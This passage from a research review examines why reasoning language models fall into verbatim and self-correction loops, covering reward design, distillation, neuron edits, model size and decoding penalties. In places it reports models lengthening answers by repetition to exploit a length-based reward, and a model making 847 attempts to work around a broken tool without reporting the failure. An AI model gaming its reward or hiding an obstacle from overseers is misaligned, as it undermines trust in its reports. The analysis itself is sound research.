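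The sentence-loop results also weaken the incentives account. DeepSeek trained the R1 distillations by imitation alone, while Alibaba trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning, yet the 32-billion-parameter distillation had about six times as many sentence loops. If the rewards were the main cause, QwQ-32B should loop more. Adding a light round of reinforcement learning to Phi-4-reasoning also hardly changed its loop rate. These comparisons suggest that the imitated text, or how well the student model learned it, matters more than the rewards.

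Looping also depends on decoding. The 7-billion-parameter distillation produced sentence loops in 61% of answers at a temperature of 0.1 but in 3.9% at 1.0, close to the 2.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reasoning training may make another retry the most likely continuation, but the decoder largely determines whether the model keeps generating it.

### From an impasse to a fixed loop

Duan and colleagues describe how sentence loops develop. The reasoning reaches an impasse, and words like "But" and "Wait" become more frequent. The model then returns to the same few ideas in different words, and finally repeats the same wording.

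The repeated ideas were often retractions or fresh starts, such as "Wait, let me think differently" and "But this is not correct, as it leads to contradictions". A correction loop had therefore turned into a verbatim loop.

Just before the loop began, attention concentrated on earlier words like "But" and "Wait". Once the loop had formed, attention concentrated on the opening tokens (the attention sinks) and the most recent ones, a pattern the paper calls V-shaped. The most recent tokens all belong to the loop, so this pattern reinforces the loop.

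The paper interprets the attention to "But" and "Wait" as a cause of the loop. That may be right, but the same observations would result if the impasse caused both the hesitant words and the loop. Removing some of those words, or reducing the attention they receive, would help show which explanation is right. Digit loops seem to start differently, when a calculation such as a recurring decimal fills the recent text with a repeating pattern.

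An impasse on LoopBench can also be permanent because the problem has no solution. In one printed problem, the task is to find a route across a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and the route must avoid every point between the start and the goal whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The sum starts at 0, ends at 36 and changes by 1 with each move, so any route must pass through a point with a sum of 3, and all of those are blocked.

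One of the logic puzzles is contradictory too. In it, 16 logicians stand in a grid, and each can see every number in their row except their own. They have all been told that every row adds up to 50, so each could find their own number immediately by subtraction, yet in the puzzle nobody knows theirs for 35 rounds.

The right response to either problem is to say that it has no solution. In a looping answer, Qwen3-8B wrote that there seemed to be "no solution, but the problem says there is one", then concluded that it must have made a mistake. This is only one example, but it is what one would expect from a model whose training problems nearly all had answers. These models can also stop, since inserting an instruction to conclude got the 7-billion-parameter distillation to finish its reasoning in about four-fifths of sentence loops.

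Because its problems are flawed, LoopBench is also a poor guide to how often models loop in ordinary use. The same distilled model looped in 62% of its answers on LoopBench, but in 7% on the AIME problems, which have definite answers.

### The words that open loops

If trained doubt starts loops, many should begin with a word of doubt. Liquid AI collected about 20,000 loops from an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model and recorded the token at which each one began to repeat:

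| First token of the repeat | Loops | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 2,277 | 11.4% |
| "So" | 902 | 4.5% |
| "Alternatively" | 644 | 3.2% |
| "Wait" | 511 | 2.6% |
| "But" | 493 | 2.5% |

The company thinks models are heavily trained to fall back on such words when they are uncertain. The words are useful when they lead to a better approach or a real check, but otherwise they restart the same reasoning.

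The counts offer modest support for this. "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together begin about 8% of the loops, and the five most common tokens begin only 24%. These shares also need to be compared with normal reasoning, because if 3% of all new steps begin with "Alternatively", a 3% share of loops would be unremarkable. The first token of the repeated passage may also come well after the point where the reasoning went wrong.

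### Repetition that appears during reinforcement learning

Experiments that change the reward give more direct evidence about incentives. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a series of such experiments, most of them on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to reason on text generated by QwQ-32B-Preview.

When the only incentive was a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the model's answers grew longer until they exceeded the 16,000-token limit. Accuracy on the training problems eventually dropped to nearly zero. The share of answers that ran over the limit levelled off before reaching 100%, probably because those answers earned nothing. The paper notes that the team behind the Kimi models had also reported unstable answer lengths.

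The researchers then made the reward depend on length. Short correct answers received higher rewards than long ones, while long wrong answers were penalised less than short ones, to encourage the model to think for longer about problems it couldn't yet solve. This stabilised training at first, but with enough training the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. For example, if the penalty is 10 points for a short wrong answer and 5 for a long one, a model that is likely to be wrong can write more to reduce its penalty by up to 5 points, and repeating text is the easiest way to do that.

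This is good evidence that a reward can cause verbatim repetition, but the repetition was padding rather than a result of excessive doubt. As the repetition increased, the model used the word "alternatively" less. It padded its answers most when few of them were correct. A penalty for repeated word sequences reduced the padding, shortened the answers and improved the scores.

*Gazal-R1* (2025) reports that rewards based on length also led a medical reasoning model to repeat phrases, and that its developers added a penalty for repeated three-word sequences.

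The balance between rewards can also affect when a model stops. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one costs c. If p is the probability that the current answer is right, giving it has a positive expected reward only when

p > c / (1 + c)

The model needs to be more than 50% sure when c is 1 and more than 80% sure when c is 4. In the experiments, lowering the reward for correct answers relative to wrong ones made the reasoning longer. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* calls this "trained risk aversion". Pipis and colleagues use "risk aversion" differently, for a preference for easy steps that results from poor learning and doesn't require a reward.

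The most relevant result for correction loops comes from lowering the discount factor, which sets how much credit earlier tokens get for the final reward. At a discount factor of 0.99, a token 500 places before the end gets less than 1% of the credit that the last one gets. When the researchers lowered the factor for the correctness reward, the model switched approach more often, abandoned ideas that did not quickly lead to an answer, and scored worse. Early steps towards a solution had earned too little credit, so training did little to reinforce persisting with them. A training setting can therefore make a model switch approach too readily, though the paper doesn't report whether the switching ever became endless.

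Training over several turns raises a similar concern. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that rewarding only correctness could lead to blind trial and error or repeated guesses. The paper therefore reduces the reward with each extra turn and adds a penalty that is highest when all the model's answers are the same.

### When training rewards the loop itself

Loops can spread quickly once they are rewarded. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a run in which, for the first 360 steps, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training continued normally. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive answers counted as correct for the first time, and by step 365 training had collapsed. The timing suggests that loops did little harm until training reinforced them. The model also learned to repeat itself in ways the researchers' repetition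 measure did not detect.

Luo and colleagues found another way for training to reward loops, in on-policy distillation. The reward for each token that the student writes is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

so it is positive when the teacher considers the token more likely than the student does. Teachers tend to continue loops, so repeated tokens can score well.

In one study, researchers trained three pairs of student and teacher models on mathematics problems. They counted an answer as repetitive if its last 10,000 characters could be compressed more than tenfold. At first, almost no answers were repetitive. Then, within about 30 training steps, the share jumped to between 30% and 60%, nearly all answers ran to the length limit, and accuracy dropped sharply. Repeated tokens made up about 30% of the text after the collapse, and their average advantage was four to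 nine times that of other tokens.

Repeated tokens also had a larger advantage before the collapse, but they were too rare to have much effect. Once they became more common, training favoured them, which made them more common still. Yu and colleagues attributed the rise in loops during such training to a lack of correction, but Luo and colleagues' results suggest that the training signal can actively push the student towards repetition.

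Some developers now try to limit repetition during reinforcement learning. *MiroMind-M1* (2025) penalises repetition more heavily the earlier it starts in an answer, and its report shows steadier training with the penalty than without it. Notes on another reasoning model, *MiniMax M1*, describe a rule that cuts off an answer when 3,000 consecutive tokens each have a probability above 0.99.

These reports show that reinforcement learning can both create and remove loops. Labonne, who heads pre-training at Liquid AI, gives loop rates for a 1.2-billion-parameter reasoning model after each stage of its training. The rate was already about 15% to 16% before chat tuning began, so the loops in this model clearly did not originate in reinforcement learning. Training the model to imitate good answers barely changed the rate. Preference training, which used loops as examples of bad answers, reduced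 it substantially, and reinforcement learning then almost eliminated the loops. The reinforcement learning included a penalty for repetition, so the reward for correct answers can't explain all of that final drop.

### Answer thrashing

The clearest case of a faulty reward producing a correction loop is in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). During training, the model sometimes alternated between two answers, a behavior the company calls "answer thrashing".

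In the published example, the model has to find the area of a triangle. It correctly calculates 24, then writes that the final answer is 48. It points out the mistake ("I keep writing 48 by accident"), states the answer as 48 again, corrects it to 24, and writes 48 once more. It remarks that a demon must have possessed it. Near the end it recalculates, gets 24, and gives 48 as its final answer.

The correct answer was 24, but the training data listed 48, so training rewarded the model more for writing 48. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its own calculation. Researchers traced the model's "48" to a feature that promotes writing 48, which was already active while the model was reading the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words, and its description of one token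 in the problem included the phrase "the standard answer is 48".

The transcript resembles the seahorse failures, in which a model also prints something other than what it has announced. But the vocabulary can't be the cause here, because the model could write 24 and wrote it several times.

The diagnosis turned out to be too narrow. In the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports thrashing in cases without a wrong label, including over variable names in code. *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the card, describes a case in which the model tries to write "UseDefaultIfEmpty" and keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Anthropic now thinks that many kinds of memorised sequences can cause the problem. A faulty reward can make a model memorise such a sequence, and ordinary training text may do the same.

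Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, and does not expect to see it much in normal use. In most cases the model recovers and gives the correct answer. The loop needs both a memorised sequence that overrides the model's reasoning and a habit of checking that keeps detecting the error, without which the model would have given the wrong answer, 48.

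### Self-reproach and repeated failure

Google has not published a diagnosis of Gemini's self-reproach. One conjecture is that chat tuning gave the model an apologetic style, which became more extreme with every failure. Another is that it was continuing a pattern from human writing, since programmers often complain about themselves online when their code fails. Both could be true, and the evidence is indirect. Soligo and colleagues traced similar behaviour in Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, to chat tuning. Dhoot and Shah found that Gemma 3 kept a frustrated tone when its earlier replies had one.

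This evidence doesn't show that the self-reproach caused the loop. In the July log, Gemini was working on code that kept failing its test, and a model with a calmer style might have made the same attempts without the insults. The self-critical style is a more plausible cause of the final 86 copies of "I am a disgrace", because by then the model was only repeating the insult.

Anthropic's models show a similar combination. In Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that internal patterns associated with desperation and frustration rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task, often while its reasoning went in circles. In one case, a tool for running commands returned no output. The model tried 847 times to get around the problem, adding comments such as "This is getting desperate" to its code, and then wrote and rewrote an apology. In another, it tried to prove an inequality that can't be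 proved, and carried on after writing that it was giving up.

These patterns could help cause the retries or just accompany them. Researchers could test this by suppressing the patterns during a failing task and counting the further attempts. Either way, the 847 attempts fit the incentives account, because the sensible response after a dozen would have been to report that the tool was broken.

### Separating incentives from length

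The comparison between reasoning and chat models is correlational, and length is the most obvious confounder. A model that writes 30,000 tokens has more opportunities to loop than one that writes 1,000. Suppose the 0.8% rate of sentence loops in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the risk for every 1,000 tokens. An answer 30 times as long would then loop about 20% of the time, even if the model's tendency to loop stayed the same. That is less than half of the 44.9% for the 7-billion-parameter distillation, so length could explain much of the gap but probably not all of it. The two models also come from different versions of Qwen2.5.

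Commercial models with an optional thinking mode offer a closer comparison. In all six pairs that Duan and colleagues tested, sentence loops were more common with thinking on. The rate was 1.1% with thinking on and 0.3% with it off for Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, and 4.9% and 1.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. But thinking also makes the text longer, so these pairs don't rule out length as the cause.

A controlled test would build several reasoning models from the same pretrained one. Some would learn from solutions with many retractions, and the others from solutions of the same length and difficulty without any. Each group would then be split for reinforcement learning, with half the models getting the usual reward and half also getting 0.3 for stating that they have found no answer. Under the second reward, stopping earns more on average than continuing whenever the chance of eventually succeeding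 is below 30%. The test problems should include some without a solution. The researchers would count verbatim and correction loops per 1,000 tokens, along with the solvable problems that each model gave up on.

Changing the reward would be more informative than changing the training text. Cutting the number of retractions in the text should reduce loops even if poor learning causes them, because the model would have fewer easy ways to return to an earlier step. A small reward for stopping does not teach the model how to solve a hard problem, so if it sharply reduced correction loops, poor learning alone could not explain the result.

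## Where the accounts conflict, and what the experiments decide

Researchers disagree about whether verbatim loops and correction loops have the same cause, whether repetition comes from the training text or from some property of the network, and whether larger models loop less. Other accounts only appear to conflict, because one explains how a loop starts and the other explains why it continues.

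### Editing a few neurons

If verbatim loops and correction loops had the same cause, removing one kind should also remove the other. In the most direct test of this, Lazaridis and colleagues tried to stop four Gemma 4 models from looping by changing a small number of their internal parts.

Each model answered eight requests for factual lists, such as the episodes of *The Wire* and *Firefly*, the constellations, and the 151 original Pokémon. It answered each request eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off, with each answer limited to 1,536 tokens. Most of the lists caused few or no loops. The worst case was the smallest model, E2B, which looped in seven of eight attempts at the constellations with thinking off.

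To decide what to change, the researchers took one looping answer from each model, switched off one part of each layer at a time, and measured how this affected the probability of the loop's next token. They then ranked the neurons in promising layers by their estimated effect on that token and tested edits on complete answers. The 26-billion-parameter model (26B) divides much of its work among 3,840 small sub-networks called experts and uses only some of them for each token, so in that model they edited experts instead of neurons.

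| Model | Edit | Loops on the original questions (of 128) | Loops in the later test (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | one neuron reversed, one amplified | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 |
| E4B | three neurons switched off | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 |
| 26B | three experts switched off | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons switched off | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 |

The researchers had picked these edits for doing well on the original questions, so the later test, which used new random seeds and six other prompts, is fairer. In that test, loops fell from 46 to 12 of 384 answers. However, four of the prompts were rewordings of questions that had already caused loops. The other two, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, caused no loops before or after editing. The edits therefore reduce looping on new wordings of a few troublesome questions, but we don't know whether they would work on other subjects.

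Reversing a single neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops on the original questions, but in the later test it only reduced them from 6 to 4 of 96, preventing five loops and causing three new ones. The number of answers that finished also fell, from 90 to 81.

Lazaridis and colleagues also made five random edits to each model, matching the chosen edit in layer, type and number of parts. With thinking on, the unedited 31B looped in 27% of answers, compared with about 18% after a random edit and 6% after the chosen one. Random edits evidently prevent some loops, but editing the chosen neurons prevented more. The chosen edit also beat every random one in E4B, and in E2B with thinking off. In the 26B it did no better than the random edits, so there is no good evidence that its three experts play a special role in loops.

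### What replaced the verbatim loops

The researchers then raised the limit to about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens and asked the two larger models the three hardest questions, with thinking on. These are the results for 48 runs of each version:

| Model | Verbatim loop or list collapse | No loop detected, but unfinished at the limit | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, original | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
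| 31B, original | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits removed about half of the detected loops, but fewer runs finished than before. Most of the remaining failures were endless self-correction, often about facts the model could not recall.

Lazaridis and colleagues suggest that the edits exposed an existing problem. On this view, the model can't recall an episode title and keeps retracting its guesses. The verbatim loop is just one way such a run can end, so preventing it doesn't help the model recall the title.

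A missing fact can't be the whole explanation, though. Within the 1,536-token limit, the unedited 31B looped in five of eight attempts at *The Wire* with thinking on and in none with it off. It presumably doesn't know more titles with thinking off, but it no longer writes a long chain of thought in which to doubt them. This fits the incentives account, in which training teaches a model to retract but not to give up.

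The edits may also have damaged the model's ability to finish. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the original 31B completed the list of 88 constellations in five of eight runs. Before answering, it went through the alphabet and wrote that there were no names under W, X, Y or Z. The edited model did this in one of eight runs. In the other seven, it kept correcting itself and never reached the check.

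The detection rule can also wrongly count this check's nearly identical lines as list collapse, so an edit that removes the check can lower the loop count without preventing any loops. The researchers corrected for this in the longer runs, but some of the 31B's loops in the shorter tests may also be false alarms.

A mild repetition penalty affected the two unedited models differently. In the 26B, it reduced detected loops from 17 to 13 and unfinished runs without a detected loop from 17 to 6, so twice as many runs finished. In the 31B, it halved detected loops from 26 to 13, but the other unfinished runs rose from 6 to 17. The 26B result suggests that the two kinds of loop have something in common. The penalty may have helped the 26B because many retractions reuse phrases such as "Let me start over", which it discourages.

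The researchers also tried to stop self-correction directly by switching off experts in the 26B model that were active during its long retractions. The late verbatim loops disappeared, but the model looped in five of eight attempts at the Pokémon list, which had caused no loops before. They suspect that the same experts also do useful checking.

### Loops removed, answers still unfinished

In another model, Qwen3.5-4B, removing repetition also did not always produce an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues tested three versions of the model on 400 prompts: the original, one with 100 neurons reversed, and one trained with Liquid AI's method, which teaches a model to prefer other tokens where a loop begins. They counted loops with Liquid AI's rule.

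| Version | Answers with a loop | Answers that finished |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 181 | 95 |
| Edited | 104 | 166 |
| Preference training | 0 | 189 |

Preference training cleared all 181 original loops, but only 68 of those answers then finished, and the other 113 still ran to the 4,000-token limit. The edit cleared 111 of the loops, and 54 of those answers also ran to the limit.

We can't conclude that the 113 answers were correction loops, since some may have been sound but too long for the limit. In the original model, at least 124 answers reached the limit without a detected loop, so the limit was probably too low for many of these prompts. Reading the 113 answers and rerunning them with a higher limit would show how many were making progress.

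The result also depended on when training stopped. After a full pass through the same training examples, the model still looped in 26 answers, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 88% to 15%. In Gemma's E4B, the procedure produced only about a tenth as many training examples, and the number of loops stayed at 18 of 96.

These experiments show that training can remove verbatim repetition without producing a finished answer, so something specific to that repetition helps sustain it. They don't show that the two kinds of loop start for different reasons. Researchers could help settle this by putting the correct episode titles in the prompt, among many irrelevant ones, and asking for the list again. If not knowing the titles causes both kinds of loop, both should disappear. Any verbatim loops that remained would need another explanation, such as the repetitive format of a long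 list.

### Same training text, different outcomes

The training-text and network accounts are hard to separate because a network learns its copying behavior from text. Li and colleagues changed what models could learn from repetition and greatly reduced repetition in the models' output, but they did not vary the network's design. Vera Zúñiga instead compared finished models that had learned from the same text.

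For the comparison, Vera Zúñiga ran 96 walks in each of 17 models. Each walk started with two random tokens, and the model repeatedly added the most likely next token given only the last two. Some walks got stuck repeating a single token, such as a line break. A model counts as a "funnel" if at least 30% of its walks get stuck this way and at least 30% end at the same token. Eight of the 17 models were funnels, and a second set of random starts put every model in the same category as the first.

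Several of the models learned from The Pile, a large public collection of text. These four are also similar in size:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Walks that got stuck | Most common final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 | 43% | line break |
| GPT-Neo | 125 | 5% | "side" |
| RWKV | 169 | 0% | line break |
| Mamba | 130 | 0% | "The" |

The broad type of network can't explain why only Pythia is a funnel, because GPT-Neo is also a transformer, although RWKV and Mamba are not. The difference between Pythia and GPT-Neo also holds across sizes. Between 37% and 80% of walks got stuck in Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, compared with at most 5% in GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion.

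The two families differ more in whether the walks stay at a token than in which token they reach. In six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models, the most common final token was a line break. In the largest GPT-Neo, 59% of walks ended at a line break, but fewer than 4% got stuck on any token. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines which token attracts the walks, while something else about the network determines whether that token repeats. However, Pythia is the only family of funnels among the models trained on The Pile, so the pattern could be specific to Pythia.

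Pythia also comes in a version trained on The Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. In the 410-million-parameter models, 46% of walks got stuck after training on the ordinary text and 43% after training on the deduplicated text. This small difference is only weak evidence against the training-text account. The deduplicated collection has about 207 billion tokens, and training used about 300 billion, so training went through much of the text twice. Hernandez and colleagues also found that duplicates do the most harm at intermediate amounts, and the amount in The Pile may fall outside that range. Removing duplicate documents also leaves the repetition within each document, which is what Li and colleagues studied.

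Another test concerned inflow, Fu and colleagues' measure of how strongly other words lead to a given word. In 12 of 13 models, the most common final token was in the top tenth for inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. When Vera Zúñiga compared each final token with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, its inflow was higher in only one model. The walks evidently end at common tokens, whatever their inflow. This agrees with Li and colleagues, who found that inflow was only a small part of the problem.

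The comparison can't overturn Li and colleagues' results, because they changed the training and measured what happened, while Vera Zúñiga acknowledges having only observed existing models. Pythia and GPT-Neo differ in many ways besides their design, including vocabulary, training schedule and the order of the training text, and any of these could be responsible.

A two-token window is also very different from a chat, where the model can draw on thousands of tokens. In related work by the same author, the share of walks that got stuck fell to zero in four of six models when the window grew to 16 tokens. Adding nine tokens of text before the start could change a model's category. Nobody has shown that funnels repeat themselves more than other models when they write ordinary text.

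The two sets of results are compatible because the training text can strongly affect how much a given design repeats itself, even if another design would learn something different from the same text. Measuring both effects would require training several designs on Li and colleagues' portions of more and less repetitive text, with the same vocabulary and schedule, and comparing how often the models repeat themselves. Repetition rates should be similar among models trained on the same portion if the text matters most, or among models of the same design if the design matters most.

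### Does size matter?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less than smaller ones from the same family. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size, and infer that loops come from the way models generate text rather than from limited capacity.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different families. One of the 8-billion-parameter models that Duan and colleagues tested looped in 15% of its answers on LoopBench, compared with 50% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. The two models had different training, so this comparison says little about size. Within families, and at a temperature of 0.6, their results show a clearer pattern:

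| Model | Sentence loops | Digit loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.9% | 17.1% | 62.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.1% | 19.1% | 56.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.4% | 22.0% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 26.4% | 30.7% |

As models got larger, sentence loops became less common in both families, but digit loops became more common in Qwen3, so its total barely changed.

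Pipis and colleagues also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 distillation, and looping fell most between that model and the 7-billion one. Duan and colleagues tested no model below 7 billion. Pipis and colleagues found that looping fell by about a quarter between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Over the same range, Duan and colleagues found that sentence loops fell by a fifth at a temperature of 0.6 and by a quarter at 0.1. The two studies nearly agree where their models overlap, even though Duan and colleagues used different problems, a different definition of a loop and a repetition penalty.

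Both studies also used AIME problems, but Duan and colleagues used only 30. At a temperature of 0.6, the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter distillations looped on two, three and two problems respectively, which is too few to show a trend in either direction. Pipis and colleagues used problems from two years of the contest and generated 20 answers to each.

The measured gap between smaller and larger models depends on how a loop is defined. When Pipis and colleagues required 60 copies of a sequence instead of 20, the looping rate for the smallest R1 distillation barely changed, from 76% to 72%, but the rate for the largest fell from 37% to 22%. Larger models may get out of loops more often. Their loops may also start later or repeat longer passages, which would leave room for fewer copies.

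It isn't clear why digit loops became more common in larger Qwen3 models. Larger models may spend longer following the instruction to write out every digit, and so reach more recurring decimals. Some of these decimals may be correct answers that the rule counts as loops.

The Gemma 4 results suggest that the effect of size can even reverse. This table combines the original questions and the later test for the unedited models, with 112 answers in each cell:

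| Model | Loops with thinking off | Loops with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| E2B | 13 | 6 |
| E4B | 17 | 15 |
| 26B | 8 | 11 |
| 31B | 1 | 26 |

The largest model looped least with thinking off and most with thinking on. Some of its 26 loops may be false alarms, but the runs with higher limits show the same pattern. The edited 31B finished only 10 of 48, while the two small models each finished at least 46.

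A model can finish its answer and still be wrong. On lists that the researchers could check, the unedited E2B gave about 80% of the correct entries and the 31B about 91%. A small model may write a wrong title and move on, while a larger one detects the mistake and tries again. Larger models would then loop less on mathematics problems, because they are better at finding the next step, but more on questions where they can detect a mistake but can't produce the right answer. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody has counted how often each Gemma model detects its mistakes.

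These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because models in the same family can still differ in their training. The maze experiments did, and smaller networks returned to the start more often. A similar test on real models would require training several sizes on identical text and counting verbatim and correction loops separately, both on problems the models can solve and on questions about facts they lack.

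### How loops start and why they last

Poor learning and self-reinforcement are compatible explanations, since both can contribute to a single loop. The tests with teacher models suggested that a student model enters a loop partly because of what it has failed to learn, and that self-reinforcement helps explain why even a better model can stay in one.

Lee and colleagues separate these two stages mathematically. If a model has a 20% chance of entering a loop and then a 99% chance of staying in it at each step, the chance that it enters and stays for 100 steps is 0.2 × 0.99^100, or about 7.3%. Halving the chance of entry lowers this to 3.7%, while reducing the chance of staying from 99% to 98% instead lowers it to 2.7%.

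They applied this idea to pruned (cut-down) models. With greedy decoding, pruning and brief retraining raised the share of repetitive outputs from 27% to about 63%. Lee and colleagues propose two reasons. A pruned model gives more probability to tokens that were very unlikely under the original, and these may lead into a loop. It also tends to favour a single continuation where the original gave several about equal probability, which leaves fewer ways out of a loop.

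The researchers tested two ways of retraining the pruned model. FOCUS trains it to match the original model's probabilities, with more weight on tokens the original is confident about. RePAIR takes pairs of continuations that start just before a repetition and trains the pruned model to prefer the original's continuation to its own repetitive one. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 7.3% of outputs were repetitive after the pruned model was simply trained to match the original's probabilities. This fell to 2.2% when the researchers added RePAIR, 1.7% when they used FOCUS instead, and 0.6% with both.

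To measure persistence separately, they took 1,000 pairs of consecutive sentences from Wikipedia articles, kept the first sentence of each pair and repeated the second ten times. They recorded the probability the model gave to continuing the repetition. Because they supplied the copies, the result could not depend on how a loop starts. After ordinary imitation, this probability rose quickly to a high level. With FOCUS it rose more slowly, and adding RePAIR lowered it further.

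This shows that training can make loops easier to leave. But Lee and colleagues designed FOCUS mainly to stop models from entering loops, and it also reduced persistence, so its success doesn't show how much each stage contributes to the harm from pruning. To find out, they would also need to measure how often each model enters a loop, including loops it soon leaves.

*ShortOPD* (2026), another study of pruning, found that loops depend on how much of the network remains. Repetition increased as the researchers removed up to 12 layers, while the text stayed coherent. Beyond about 13 layers, the output broke down into unrelated tokens and repetition fell sharply, even though the model was more damaged. Repetition returned only when almost nothing of the network remained, as endless copies of a single token. Damage alone evidently doesn't explain loops of whole phrases, because the model also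 has to work well enough to copy them, which fits the network account.

Studies also disagree about when a loop starts. Lee and colleagues prevented many loops by changing two tokens where the repetition began, which suggests a sudden start. Duan and colleagues trained a detector on the internal states of reasoning models, and it predicted 64% to 76% of sentence loops, typically more than 1,300 tokens before the wording repeated. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal answers, so the early signs are real but not very reliable.

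Differences in the text probably explain much of this. Lee and colleagues studied 200-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, where nothing prevents the model from moving on to another sentence. A reasoning model may already have been stuck on a problem for a thousand tokens. Changing two tokens could stop it from repeating a sentence without getting it any closer to a solution.

The part of a network where a loop is visible may also not be the best place to prevent it. When E2B was looping on the constellations, it gave the first part of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997. Lazaridis and colleagues found that switching off one component in any of layers 13 to 15 reduced this probability to below 0.02. But switching off a few neurons in layer 15 only made the model repeat a different constellation.

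The edits that worked best were in layer 10. The most important neuron there changed the probability of "Scorpius" by less than 0.0001 at that point in the text. The researchers think its small effects add up over hundreds of tokens, long before the repetition becomes obvious. An experiment that measures only the effect on the next token in an established loop would miss this neuron, even though changing it can help prevent the loop.

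Repeating the two-token test on reasoning models would connect these findings. Researchers could change tokens where the wording first repeats and, in separate copies of the same answers, where the detector first raises an alarm. They would then count the answers that finish correctly, those that loop again, and those in which the model keeps correcting itself until the limit. If the later change stopped the repetition but only the earlier one led to more correct answers, the verbatim loop would be a symptom of a problem that began well before it.

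## Ways to prevent or end a loop, and what each costs

Most remedies act on the repeated wording. If the repetition is only the last stage of a problem that began much earlier, these remedies can stop the repetition without producing an answer. In the tests on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, many outputs stopped repeating but never finished. The remedies also differ in who can apply them. A user can change only the conversation, whoever runs the model can change how it picks tokens, and the developer can retrain it.

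### What a user can do

Stopping the run always ends the loop, but what to do next is less obvious.

Running the same request again may be enough to avoid a loop. Many loops depend on one or two token choices, so a new random draw can avoid them, although at temperature 0 the second run will usually be the same as the first. But some requests loop almost every time. The smallest Gemma 4 model looped so often on the 88 constellations that a user would need eight attempts on average to get one answer without a loop.

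Rewording the request does not reliably prevent loops. When Lazaridis and colleagues reworded four of their list questions, the unedited Gemma 4 models still looped in 46 of 256 answers. Switching off thinking helped the larger models but not the smaller ones.

Starting a new chat removes the repeated text that makes further repetition likely, but the evidence that this helps is indirect. When a teacher model took over a student model's answer before the final loop had formed, it often made progress, but once the repetition had started, it usually continued the loop. This suggests going back to a point before the repetition began rather than adding "stop repeating yourself" after it. However, one Gemini 3 user reported that starting a new chat did not help, and a new chat can't help much if the request itself causes the loop.

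Users can also tell the model that "there is none" is an acceptable answer, or that it may leave a blank for any title it can't recall. This targets correction loops by giving the model a way to finish without the missing fact. Here too the evidence is indirect. Inserting an instruction to conclude ended most sentence loops in one small reasoning model, though a finished answer can still be wrong. Most models also gave the right answer about the seahorse emoji when "no" was one of two options in a vote. The likely drawback is that a model will sometimes give up on something it could have found. Researchers could measure this by asking the same questions with and without the extra sentence, about things that exist and things that don't.

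### Temperature

Developers usually recommend sampling settings for their models. Chen and Wang used these settings for Qwen3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-4-mini, and in each case the temperature was 0.6 and top-p was 0.9 or 0.95. Gemma 4's default temperature is 0.7.

Raising the temperature makes loops rarer, but it can make answers worse. At a temperature of 1 without truncation, Llama-3.1-8B's structured outputs no longer looped to the length limit, but they contained only 47% of the items the prompts asked for, down from 66% under the recommended settings. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose from 34% to 40%, probably because loops had been ruining so many of its answers. Duan and colleagues found that digit loops persisted even at temperature 1.

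A result from Liquid AI suggests that higher temperatures sometimes raise benchmark scores by preventing loops rather than by improving the reasoning. An early version of the company's LFM2.5-2.6B model scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After the company had trained most of the loops away, the model scored best at temperatures close to 0.

### Penalties on repeated tokens

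Most software for running models offers three penalties on tokens that have already appeared. Here z is a token's logit and n is the number of times it has appeared:

| Penalty | New logit | Result for z = 12, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative, ρ = 1.1 | z / ρ if z is positive, z × ρ if negative | 10.9 |
| Presence, β = 1 | z − β | 11 |
| Frequency, α = 0.5 | z − αn | 7 |

The multiplicative penalty is flawed because its effect depends on the absolute size of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but it raises this token's logit from 12 to 22, so dividing by 1.1 subtracts 2 instead of about 1.1. The same setting can therefore be weak in one model and strong in another.

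A more serious problem is that all three penalties apply to a repeated token regardless of the text immediately before it. They penalize a quotation mark that the format requires in the same way as the next word of a loop. If a model writes 50 records with four quotation marks in each, by the end a frequency penalty of only 0.1 has lowered the quotation mark's logit by 20.

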